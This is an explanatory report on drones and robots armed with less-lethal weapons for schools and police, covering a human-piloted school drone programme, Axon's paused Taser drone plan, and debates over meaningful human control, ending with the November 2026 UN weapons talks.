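# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Non-Lethal Force in Civilian Spaces

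## How a machine gets from detecting a threat to using force

Drones, robots and fixed devices can carry Tasers, pepper gel and other weapons designed to stop a person without killing. On the armed drones now on sale to schools in the United States, human pilots control both the flight and the weapons. Software increasingly recognises threats, launches drones and steers them to the scene before any force is used. Police, manufacturers, legislators and civil-liberties groups disagree about how much software should do and whether these machines should be armed at all.

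Deltona High School in Florida keeps small drones in armoured boxes in its hallways. If a teacher presses an alert button to report a gunman, the alarm goes to a control room about a thousand miles away in Austin, Texas, and a pilot there flies a drone out of its box. The company that runs the drones aims to confront the attacker within 15 seconds (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The pilot sees the person on a screen and must choose whether to speak, spray, ram or hold off. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, said in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators use the drone's two-way radio to try to talk the child into putting it down. If someone is already shooting, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel. Bill King, one of the founders, says people often ask him whether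 artificial intelligence operates the drones and are reassured when he tells them it does not.

The company appears in press reports under two names, Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense. As of July 2026, it had tested the drones in simulations but had never used them against a real attacker, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026).

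### The weapons

A less-lethal weapon is designed to stop a person without killing them, but it can still injure or kill. Because any weapon can kill, the Geneva Academy's *Geneva Guidelines on Less-Lethal Weapons and Related Equipment in Law Enforcement* (2018) avoid the word "non-lethal", which sellers and legislators still use.

Electric weapons such as the Taser fire barbed probes and use a current to make the muscles contract. Chemical weapons such as pepper spray, pepper gel and tear gas irritate the eyes and airways. Impact weapons hit the body with blunt projectiles, such as foam or rubber rounds. Light and sound weapons (strobes, sirens, flash-bang grenades) dazzle, deafen or disorient. The machine can also ram a person.

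Some products combine several of these. According to the Inquirer, the school drones carry strobes, sirens and pepper gel and can ram a person at 60 mph. Reports differ on whether they also fire projectiles. Dawn reported that they fire none, while Blad described pepper balls and The Texas Tribune's *Photos* described "powdered bullets". This matters to anyone writing rules for the drones, because a ball that bursts on the body is an impact weapon as well as a chemical one.

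### The setting: drones that answer emergency calls

Most of the automation has developed around aircraft that carry cameras. MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023) defined a drone-as-first-responder programme as one in which a police department stations drones around its area, ready to launch as soon as an emergency call comes in. The drones are meant to give responders a live view of the scene. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018. According to the city police department's own figures, cited by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari in *Regulating Police Robots*, drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for ground units, and in nearly a quarter of cases the drone's operator closed the call without sending anyone.

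The idea has spread fast among US public safety agencies. By February 2026 more than 1,000 held the federal waivers they need to automate drone operations and start a programme, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained. *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (Cree, 2026) reports that Tucson began a one-year trial in December 2026 and expects drones to reach fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues in two to three minutes.

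Some departments have ruled out arming these drones. The DC Metropolitan Police Department's *Uses and Parameters* bars all weapons from its drones, including less-lethal ones. But an armed drone would need the same docks and waivers as an unarmed one, and much of the same software, and the businesses that sell drones and weapons to police are moving closer together. Axon, which makes the Taser, is to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to US and Canadian police in a $1.2 billion deal, according to Roebuck's November report, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026).

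### From the first signal to the record

Isaacs and colleagues adopt a common definition of a robot as a machine that senses, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. Those three stages are too few for a machine that can hurt someone, so it helps to follow nine: sensing, classification, alert, dispatch, approach, identification, warning, firing, and finally aftercare and record-keeping.

Sensing can begin with a person. In the school system, a teacher sees or hears something and reports it with an app or a panic button. In a police programme, someone usually calls 911. Cameras and microphones can also detect threats. Government Technology reported that the company's plan links its drones to a digital map of the school with built-in sensors and surveillance cameras.

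A threat detector is software that classifies data from cameras, microphones or other sensors, for example by labelling a sound "gunshot" or a shape "gun". Many schools already own one, usually an AI camera system or a weapons scanner at the door. Isaacs and colleagues also mention South Korean patrol robots designed to detect aggressive behaviour and American ones that flag people in restricted areas. Detectors sometimes raise false alarms, reporting a threat where there is none. Teachers can too, and Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, told the Inquirer that a false alarm might lead a remote pilot to mistake a police officer for the gunman.

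The alert carries that classification to someone who can act on it. In Austin it reaches a 12-person team that watches the drones round the clock, according to The Washington Times (2025). The staff can look into the report and alert first responders while they activate the drones, The Texas Tribune reported. A drone may therefore be in the hallway before anyone in the control room knows whether the alarm is real. Several teachers may also press their buttons at once, the safety consultant Michael Dorn told Blad, and by the time the staff have worked out where the attacker is, he may have moved to another part of the building.

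In the school system, the company's protocols require its human operators to activate the drones. Police equipment requires less human involvement. Motorola Solutions advertises a docking station, made by the drone company BRINC, from which a drone can launch, land and recharge autonomously. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reports that drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, leave their docks in as little as 20 seconds. Departments can also tie launches to gunshot-detection microphones, so the first report may come from software rather than a caller. EFF warned that this would concentrate flights over the neighbourhoods that have the microphones, a disproportionate number of them Black.

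Police and school systems differ most in how the drone reaches the threat. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* reported that police departments are buying drones that navigate with AI and can follow a single vehicle across a city, although the FAA's *Drone Debrief* still describes licensed pilots deploying them. The school drones depend on skilled pilots, and the company recruited its five from competitive drone racing. A colleague in the control room maps the route for the pilot. The drones cannot get through a closed door unless somebody opens it, but they carry lances that can break windows not covered with ballistic film.

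Identifying the person who poses a threat is a separate step from classifying the threat. A detector or a teacher may be right that there is a gun in the building, but the drone may still go to the wrong person. Lavarello's other fear was that a drone would target a fleeing student. In the school system, the pilot identifies the person through the drone's camera, with help from teachers and police who are in contact with the control room. A careful look at this stage can also show that there is no threat. In Chula Vista, a caller reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed. Software can also do part of this step. Isaacs and colleagues describe Chinese patrol robots that scan faces for suspects in a database, which the Washington department prohibits its drones from doing.

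The warning comes next, if there is one. The Washington Times reported that pilots use a loudspeaker to order a shooter to drop the gun, and that refusal leads to escalating measures, including sirens, pepper balls and flash-bangs. According to Oborski, pilots give no such order to a person who is already firing. When there is an order, somebody also has to judge whether the person has obeyed it. During a drill at a high school in Boerne, Texas, the company staged a surrender for the drone's camera, and a pilot in a real case would have to recognize the same gesture from a live video feed.

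In every armed system described so far, the pilot decides whether to fire. A command to fire the gel passes through the controller, the software and hardware that turn sensor readings and human commands into movement and firing. The pilot's decision is carried out correctly only if the controller works, and Isaacs and colleagues list malfunctions, signal problems and hacking among the risks of police robots.

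The company has shown drones bringing medical supplies to actors who played the wounded, but people must still care for anyone with pepper gel in the eyes or a head injury from a collision. Recordkeeping is easier to automate, because the pilots work from live video and audio that the company could store, but officials would still have to decide how to use the recordings. Florida, which is paying for the trial at Deltona and two other schools, plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The state could not learn from those measures whether a pilot had sprayed the right person.

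### How much of the decision a human makes

Being "in control" can mean several things. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew up five levels of control for United Nations talks on military weapons (Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*), ranging from a human who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that selects and attacks targets by itself. Some levels need adapting for police and school machines. Isaacs and colleagues provide the lower end of the scale from civilian robotics, where a remotely controlled robot may help with part of a task, by avoiding a wall or steadying a grip. In the table below, "the person" means anyone the machine may use force against.

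| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out commands | Finds the person, aims and fires | No force |
| Machine-assisted aiming | Keeps the weapon pointed at the person | Picks the person and fires | No force |
| Operator approval | Proposes a person as the target | Accepts or refuses | No force |
| Operator veto | Picks the person and begins to act | May stop it | Force |
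| Full autonomy | Picks the person and applies force | Has no part at that moment | Force |

The last column shows that the sharpest break is between approval and veto. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off by a lost signal, a machine that needs approval won't use force, but one that is subject only to a veto will. Much also depends on how the veto works. Sharkey's version gives the human a restricted time to object, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapted the ladder, describe a human who supervises the machine and can override its choices and abort the attack. Either arrangement could be marketed as "human oversight", but continuous supervision is a very different job from having, say, two seconds to press a button.

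*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses the military term "human-out-of-the-loop" for the bottom of the table, where robots can select targets and deliver force without human input. The corresponding term for civilian settings is "autonomous use of force", which means force applied to a person whom the machine selected, without a human decision about that person at that moment. A human may still have decided something earlier. Isaacs and colleagues describe "executive control", in which an operator gives a robot a high-level goal and the robot carries it out; some security robots already patrol this way. If executive control were applied to force, the goal would become a standing instruction, such as an order to spray anyone holding a gun. A human would have written that order, perhaps months before, without knowing who would be sprayed.

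Machine-assisted aiming would often be harmless by comparison. A pilot who has chosen a target may well hit bystanders less often if software steadies the nozzle. But in a crowded corridor, the software has to keep tracking the right person as people cross in front of each other, and if it switches to someone else, the software rather than the pilot has determined who is targeted.

A single machine can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a robot may be under remote control for one task, navigate under supervision for another and patrol alone for a third. A system can therefore be automatic at every step except the last. For example, a microphone registers a bang, software labels it a gunshot, a dock opens, and a drone flies itself to the address and locks its camera on to a figure. A remote operator then decides whether to press a button to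 use force. Most of these parts are already on sale in separate products. The operator would see a scene that software had found, framed and labelled, and would have only the few seconds left after the flight to question it, though a seller could still truthfully say that a human decides on every use of force.

The armed school drones are far from that arrangement. Pilots in Austin guide them through the hallways, as CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* also reported in July 2026, so they belong in the table's first row. The need to respond quickly creates pressure to move down the rows. Justin Marston, the company's other founder, told the Inquirer that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, and every step that software takes over from a person could save some of that time.

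There are three main positions on such machines. Supporters want schools and police to deploy them, because a drone can reach an attacker before an officer does and may stop him without a bullet. A second group would allow them only if a human understands, decides on and answers for each use of force, a requirement called meaningful human control. Opponents want a ban on arming drones and robots for use among civilians, whether or not a human controls them.

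## The case for arming drones and robots with less-lethal weapons

Supporters of armed drones start from the short range of the less-lethal weapons that officers already carry. A Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most, because thin wires have to carry the current from the handset to the probes. Axon's newer Taser 10 reaches about 45 feet. An officer facing an armed man across a car park may well be further away than that, so the only weapon he has that can reach the man is his gun.

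Rick Smith, Axon's founder, sees killing as a technology problem. Police1's *Axon's Rick Smith envisions a world where cops no longer kill* reported this view when he presented his book *The End of Killing* to a conference of police chiefs. He thinks officers will stop shooting people once they have something that works better than a bullet, but he did not expect handheld weapons to reach that point soon. He told Police Magazine that the best range for the electric weapon he had in mind was 30 feet, that beyond it officers would for a while "have to use firearms", and that sending electricity to a person without a wire was "really science fiction". If the wires cannot get much longer, the weapon has to be brought closer to the person, and using a drone to do this risks equipment rather than an officer's life.

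Distance also lets the operator wait longer before using force. A pilot in another building is in no danger, so he can keep talking, pull the drone back, or accept losing it. Axon included this principle in the rules it published in June 2022, which require a pilot who is personally safe to calm the situation if he can and to use the least force necessary.

Axon reviewed The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and estimated that officers could likely have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. It estimated that a longer-range handheld Taser might prevent around 40% of the deaths, and the two together up to 72%, so the drone would add about 32 percentage points to what the better handheld weapon could achieve alone. Axon gave The Markup no details of its method when asked. Even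 where police could have sent a drone, it might not have worked, and it is disputed whether officers who carry Tasers shoot less often.

In schools, the argument depends more on response time than on range. Justin Marston of Campus Guardian Angel says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, while police take five to eight minutes to arrive. If both figures are right, the attacker has shot most of his victims before police arrive. Marston concludes that the response has to be instantaneous and affordable, and he cannot see how to do that without robots, as he said in Beecher Local's *States consider drones to stop school shootings* (2026).

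Police are sometimes much faster than that. Von Quednow writes in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* that deputies reached a school near Denver within two minutes in 2019, during the shooting. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in 2022, faster arrival would not have helped, because officers reached the building and then waited more than an hour before entering the classroom. Marston's answer to this kind of delay is that sending in a drone doesn't risk an officer's life. "We don't care if we get shot," he said of his drones to Community Impact (2026), adding that, according to the FBI, an officer gets shot in half of all mass shootings.

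### Axon's plan for schools

Smith described in his 2019 book how drones could defend schools. On June 2, 2022, nine days after the Uvalde school shooting, he announced that Axon had begun to develop a Taser drone for schools and other public places. The drone was one of three parts of a plan to stop mass shootings in under 60 seconds.

The first part of Axon's plan was a camera network. A partner company, Fusus, would let schools and businesses share their security feeds with the police, and its chief executive said that human and AI monitoring, along with panic buttons, could identify a threat "before a shot is fired". The second was virtual-reality training for officers. The third was the drone, with a miniature Taser, remote piloting software from DroneSense, and Axon's algorithms to help the operator aim. Axon promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full product in 2024.

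*The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a concept video in which the drones wait in school ceilings, in housings much like smoke detectors, until a teacher presses a panic button and a trained pilot takes over remotely. Answering questions on Reddit, Smith said the drones could carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker for giving orders, and could ram the attacker if the darts failed.

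Smith (2022), in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings*, compared the drones to sprinklers, which hold back a fire until the fire brigade arrives. According to Axon's announcement, about 3,500 people died in fires in the United States in 2020 and 45,222 died of firearm injuries, yet modern buildings all have equipment to fight fires and none to stop a gunman. Smith believed that a system to stop shooters could cost no more than fire suppression. He also estimated that 50 to 100 drones would cost as much as one armed guard, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*.

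The comparison with sprinklers, which Marston also uses, overstates the case for the drone. The firearm total includes suicides and killings in private homes, which a drone in a school ceiling would not prevent. The drone's task is also harder. A sprinkler wets whatever is underneath it, and if it goes off by mistake the result is water damage, while a drone must find one person among hundreds and avoid hitting the others.

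Smith accepted that the idea sounded "faintly ludicrous to some" and attached conditions. The drones must never carry a weapon meant to kill. A human, specifically "a highly trained law enforcement official", must make every decision to use force and take moral and legal responsibility for it. Agencies must record every use of force and submit the recording to an oversight committee.

His book had gone further in automating the steps before the weapon fires. In it he imagines a shooting at a daycare centre with a drone already installed in the room. An algorithm listens constantly for gunshots, much as a phone listens for "Hey Siri". It works out the direction of the sound and, in combination with a panic alarm, releases the drone within a second. Software on the drone looks for muzzle flashes. Police then fire the Taser remotely, no more than two seconds after the first shot. A human still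 fires, but only after the system has launched the drone, flown it and found a suspect, which leaves the officer perhaps a second to judge whether the system is right.

Smith paused the project within days, as nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over it. In a statement printed by Police Magazine, he said the delivery date had been "an expression of what could be possible" and not a launch schedule. In 2023 a spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring the concept and had no product to sell.

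### The drones at Deltona

Campus Guardian Angel, which began in December 2023, has put something like Smith's plan into schools. Marston took the idea from the war in Ukraine. He told Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, that members of Ukraine's special forces had said the enemy shot down their drone only once in 600 missions. He reasoned that a company could place small drones in schools in advance, fly them from one central office and sell this as a service.

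A campus gets between 20 and 90 drones, depending on its size. Deltona High School's plan called for 39. The drones sit in boxes near the ceiling that look like air-conditioning units, and they come out only when a staff member reports an imminent threat to life, Marston said in Central Florida Public Media's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026). He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife.

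Software also plays a part, though it does not launch the drones. Volusia County's schools already use AI gun detection, and the company's co-founder Bill King told ClickOrlando (2026) that it gives his team "a location and a picture of the guy". If someone takes a gun out of a truck in the car park, King gets an alert. The pilots could therefore have a particular person in mind before any teacher presses a button.

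When an alarm comes in, the screens in Austin show a three-dimensional model of the school, in which the pilots have already rehearsed. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes response teams of 11 people, four of them pilots. One person tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots towards it, another picks the most useful camera views, and others talk to teachers, students and parents. The company planned four such teams for Texas so that it could handle four attacks at once. Many of the staff are former soldiers or SWAT officers, but they work for a private company, and the design omits Smith's condition that a law enforcement official should decide on force.

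The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15, and "degrade or incapacitate" him within 60. If he ignores the siren and the order to surrender, Marston says, the pilots cover him in pepper spray, which should make it hard for him to see or aim. If he keeps going, they fly a drone into him at 50 or 60 mph, an impact Marston likens to a blow from a baseball bat, which can kill. If the attacker destroys one drone, others replace it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention*.

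The most plausible version of the case is that drones can be useful without defeating the gunman. KERA's *North Texas school districts look to technology to secure campuses* (2025) reported that the stated goal at a demonstration near Dallas was to occupy and threaten him until police arrived. While he is fending off drones, he is not attacking children. The drones can also show what is around a corner while the school's guard stays behind it, and the team in Austin can tell arriving officers through an earpiece what is ahead.

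### Where the drones are and what they cost

Public money has paid for most of the trials.

| State | Schools | Funding | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deltona, Boyd H. Anderson and Godby high schools | $557,000 from the state, then another $564,000 for the following school year | Installed, with final work under way in August 2026 |
| Georgia | Five high schools | $550,000 from the state | Selected in May 2026; in use by August, according to Marston |
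| Colorado | John Adams Academy | The school's own funds | Due to start when the school opened in August 2026 |

Deltona is the best documented of these. WTXL watched workers connect and mount the drones there, and in October Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, still described it as the first Florida school to try them. In Georgia, the chosen schools were still deciding in early summer whether to take part, and one of the original five had already dropped out, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. In Colorado, KCNC reported that the academy went ahead even though county leaders did not vote on $200,000 in security funding they had been expected to approve.

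A school that leases the equipment pays about 50 cents per square foot a year, including the response team, Marston told Blad. A school that buys the drones and boxes pays about 25 cents per square foot a year for operations. Leasing for a 200,000-square-foot building would cost about $100,000 a year. Marston argues that this is cheaper than an officer on every campus. Some poorer districts don't have a guard at every elementary school, and without a drone, the schools that lack one would have to wait for the police.

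As of July 2026, no drone had faced a real attacker, and reports since then describe only installation and testing. The trials are unlikely to change that, because only nine schools are taking part and Education Week counted 13 school shootings with deaths or injuries nationwide in roughly the first five months of 2026. When their grants end, Florida and Georgia will probably know whether the batteries held their charge and whether parents liked the idea, but they will have learned little about whether the drones stop attackers.

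The evidence for that comes from the company. It had given 25 demonstrations by early 2026, The Texas Tribune reported, and it has run joint exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI. In the most demanding trial Marston describes, the drones faced three special forces shooters playing the attackers. He says it proved that waves of cheap drones could overwhelm even elite soldiers. Opponents who can duck and shoot back are a far better test than a dummy, but the company has published no hit rates or times from the trial. Marston also told Denver7 that, by the company's analysis, its drones would probably have saved most of the lives lost in all the major school shootings. He concedes that outsiders need more evidence, and the company has applied for grants to fund a formal study, which he hopes will appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

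### Doors, armour and moving targets

Several objections concern whether the drones would work, and the most serious is that the drones at Deltona start in the hallways and cannot open closed doors. The emergency buttons that teachers wear under laws in Florida and Georgia summon the drones but also trigger a lockdown, so people shut the doors in the drones' way. The lockdown helps if the attacker is in the corridor, because the students are behind locked doors and he is not, but if he is inside a classroom, the drones would have to enter through a window.

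The drones' lances can't get through glass covered with ballistic film, and Texas requires window film in its schools to slow down intruders. The better a school has protected its windows, the fewer ways in a drone may have. Marston says that at Uvalde his pilots would have caught the gunman in the car park or the corridor, and failing that would have been able to "breach the classroom". His claim about the car park and corridor is more convincing than his claim about the classroom. The drone in Smith's fictional daycare avoids the problem because it is already in the room, but a school would need one in every classroom to do the same.

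Michael Dorn, the safety consultant who worries about several teachers pressing their buttons at once, also told Blad that past gunmen moved incredibly quickly and that the company's assumptions do not match how these attacks unfold. The company can partly answer this objection, because it has drones spread through the building, live feeds from the school's cameras and a person whose only task is to track the threat. A drone that flies at 50 mph indoors will catch up with any gunman if the cameras cover the place he has run to.

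Body armour affects each weapon differently. In the Buffalo supermarket shooting of May 2022, the gunman's armour stopped a bullet fired by a security guard. It would probably have stopped a Taser probe too, because the probes must reach the skin or the clothing close to it. Pepper gel works on the eyes and airways, so a vest doesn't protect against it, though goggles or a gas mask would. Ramming might still knock an armoured man off balance. Against armour, the school drones therefore look better than Axon's design, but a determined attacker can read about them and buy a mask. King hopes that attackers who know about the drones will instead give up, because he says school shooters want an attack to follow their plan.

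Even a gunman with no protection might keep shooting. "A killer can continue to shoot through distractions," one critic told The Washington Times. Demonstrations cannot settle whether this would happen. In August, the drones at John Adams Academy circled a dummy, photographed by The Colorado Sun (2026), which could not react as an armed teenager might, by firing blindly down a hallway with gel in their eyes.

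Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant writing for his firm, National School Safety and Security Services, makes a broader complaint about such events. He points out that promotional videos typically show one obvious attacker in an otherwise empty corridor, whereas in a real attack students are running, armed officers are arriving, and spray drifts onto people with asthma. He wants independent tests before any school buys the system, and would rather spend the money on staff who know the students. Marston answers the last point by returning to the comparison with fire sprinklers. He says a school should have fire drills and extinguishers, and should stop a pupil who is planning arson, but he would not send his children to one that relied on those measures and had no sprinklers.

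### Letting software fire

The argument for speed could also support letting software decide when to fire. Software does not panic, and it does not get tired or bored over months of watching for an attack that never comes. It does not have to wait for a picture to reach Austin and a command to travel back. It could keep working after the connection failed, and a fifth simultaneous attack would not overwhelm it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued similarly that a military robot with no need to protect itself can hold its fire in uncertain situations where a frightened soldier might shoot.

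Companies selling drones to schools and police reject this conclusion. Smith wrote that humans must control all of a drone's decisions, and Axon promised that an authenticated operator would make every decision to use force. Marston and King advertise their drones as "human-piloted". The closest product on the market to an autonomous armed drone is an unarmed camera drone. SoundThinking's *Drone as First Responder for Campus* describes a system in which microphones pick up a gunshot, staff at a review centre confirm it, and a drone then launches "without manual intervention".

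A machine's lack of fear is a weak reason to automate. A pilot a thousand miles away is not afraid for his life either, so remote control already provides most of that benefit. Fatigue is a better reason, although a company can also address it with shorter shifts.

Removing human delay matters more when the rest of the system is fast. Campus Guardian Angel allows 15 seconds to reach the attacker and up to a minute to stop him. Most of that time is spent on flying and the struggle, so taking a second or two off the decision to spray would change little. In Smith's daycare, where the shot, the launch and the search all fit into two seconds, the human is the slowest part of the system. Automating the earlier steps therefore strengthens the argument for automating the final decision to use force, whatever a company says about its intentions today.

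A person can also notice a mistake in those seconds. The drone operator in Chula Vista who saw that a reported gun was a cigarette lighter needed time to look at it.

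## The case for requiring a human decision behind every use of force

People who would allow armed machines only under human control want someone to look before any machine uses force, as the operator in Chula Vista did. They call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from a dispute about weapons of war.

The British government has long said that its weapons will always remain under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, wanted more than that assurance, and its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. A commander who approves a weapon in general would not satisfy that duty, because he has not decided on any particular attack. An operator who merely obeys would not satisfy it either, and Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that control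 must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

As the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, people often dropped the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that what humans had to control could then be the weapon system, its critical functions (choosing and attacking targets) or each attack. A police chief who decides when to buy a police drone and when to ground it controls the system. Whoever writes the rules by which its software picks people out controls the critical functions. Only someone who decides to spray a particular person at a particular moment controls the individual use of force.

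Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, offered a fuller definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They asked that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be tested and its users trained. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a group of government experts in UN talks on autonomous weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says a human should assess the legal obligations, and commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and people should be able to switch it off in time. A machine could meet all these conditions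 and still choose whom to hit, so the governments' version is much weaker than Article 36's.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential theory of meaningful human control comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) starts from an account of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that account, a person controls an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and belongs to the person. The two philosophers extended this to systems made up of people, machines and institutions, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

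One condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those humans would have had good reason to hold back, the system should have held back too.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

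Neither condition requires an operator to press a button. A pilot who sprays whomever the screen highlights, without understanding why, could fail both, while a machine that acts without an operator might in principle meet them. The theory therefore requires more than Article 36 does in one respect and less in another. A standing instruction illustrates the difference.

Suppose a school district orders its drones to respond to an alarm by spraying anyone who is holding a gun. An attacker walks down a corridor with a rifle, the software recognises the rifle, and a drone sprays him, as the district wanted. Changing one fact at a time tests for tracking. If the person with the gun is a plain-clothes deputy who has run in to help, the district has good reason not to spray him, but the drone does so anyway. If a student has wrestled the rifle away from the attacker, the drone sprays the student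 and not the attacker. If the attacker drops the rifle and pulls out a knife, the order no longer applies to him.

The district wants the system to respond to danger, but the software responds to the shape of a gun. Because a gun usually does signal danger, the system would do well in a demonstration with one armed dummy in an empty corridor. The district could add exceptions for police uniforms, raised hands or a gun that someone is laying on the floor. Each exception would make the system's responses match the danger more closely, but would also require the software to recognise something harder to recognise than a gun. The exception for uniforms also wouldn't protect a deputy in plain clothes.

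Tracing, by contrast, fails because the people who understand the system are not the people responsible for using it. The superintendent signed the order in August and can answer for it, but she may not know how often the software mistakes a phone for a pistol. An engineer at the software company knows that error rate but did not choose to arm a drone at this school. The staff in the control room could see the corridor, but the order left them nothing to decide.

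Some of this can be repaired. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2023), tried to make the theory usable by engineers and derived four properties from it:

- People state explicitly in which morally serious situations the system may act, and the system stays within them. The district might allow spraying only in a locked-down corridor before any officer has entered.
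- The humans and the software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A pilot would know, for example, that the software cannot tell a deputy from an attacker.
- A person's responsibility matches his or her ability and authority to control the system, which rules out blaming a pilot who had one second to react.
- Each action of the system leads back, through an explicit link, to a human who knew that he or she was responsible.

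The UN draft of December 2025 called for some of the same things, including realistic simulations, understandable displays and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

A district that took this seriously could restrict its order, show the superintendent the test results and have her accept responsibility in writing for the foreseeable mistakes, which might come close to satisfying both conditions. But she would be answering for a policy, and nobody would have considered the deputy. Requiring a human decision each time needs a further argument.

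### A judgement about the person in the corridor

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, made that argument while he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned governments that robots selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention endangered life in peace as well as in war. The following year he addressed police use of force and armed drones.

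He thought the case against such machines was even stronger in policing than in war. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter for being one, even if the fighter is asleep. Police officers have no enemies in that sense. They have a duty to protect everyone, including the person they use force against, and they may use force, even with less-lethal weapons, only because of what that person is doing. Even force that is unlikely to kill must be "the minimum required by the circumstances of each case", he said in the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*.

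The minimum force needed depends on facts that no one can list in advance. A boy holding a gun, for example, may be deaf or may not have heard the order to drop it. He may be lowering it slowly because he is afraid. He might put it down if someone he knew spoke to him. An officer or a pilot can weigh these facts as they appear, but someone writing a standing instruction beforehand can't.

Better software could weaken that part of the argument by recognising more of these facts, but it would not settle who answers for the result. Heyns asked who would be responsible if something went wrong when officers were less personally involved in using force. If an officer sprays a child, the child's parents, a supervisor or a court can ask what he saw and why he thought it necessary, and can test his explanation. If software does it, they can get a record of what the software detected. The superintendent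 can explain why she wrote the order, but nobody can explain why it was right to spray this child, because no person made that judgement.

Heyns also objected to the "depersonalization" of force. On this view, a machine that selects someone by description wrongs that person even if it selects correctly, because no human being has considered him. The objection is strongest when the machine kills and less convincing when it sprays pepper gel. Many people would rather be sprayed by a machine than shot by a frightened officer, and parents whose children are in a building with a gunman may not care who or what decided to use force. The point about responsibility applies much better to less-lethal weapons, since a child with a head injury from a drone collision is also owed an explanation.

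Human judgement is often poor. Officers panic, misjudge people and treat some groups worse than others. If software made far fewer mistakes, requiring a human decision would mean that more innocent people were hurt, and defenders of the rule would have to explain why an accountable decision justified those injuries. Nobody has to choose between accountability and fewer injuries yet, because companies that sell armed drones have published no error rates for software that decides to fire, and say they do not want such software.

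In his 2014 report to the UN General Assembly, quoted in Common Dreams (2014), Heyns also warned that officers might rely on a weapon's "less lethal" label and "fail to assess" whether the force was excessive. A standing instruction would build that failure into the machine, because its author would have judged the gel acceptable before anyone knew who would be in the corridor.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

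Governments have debated human control for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The latest conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wording he reports matches the outcome.

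The conference received a report that the government experts had adopted by consensus on September 4. The report includes a requirement for human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the experts had made.

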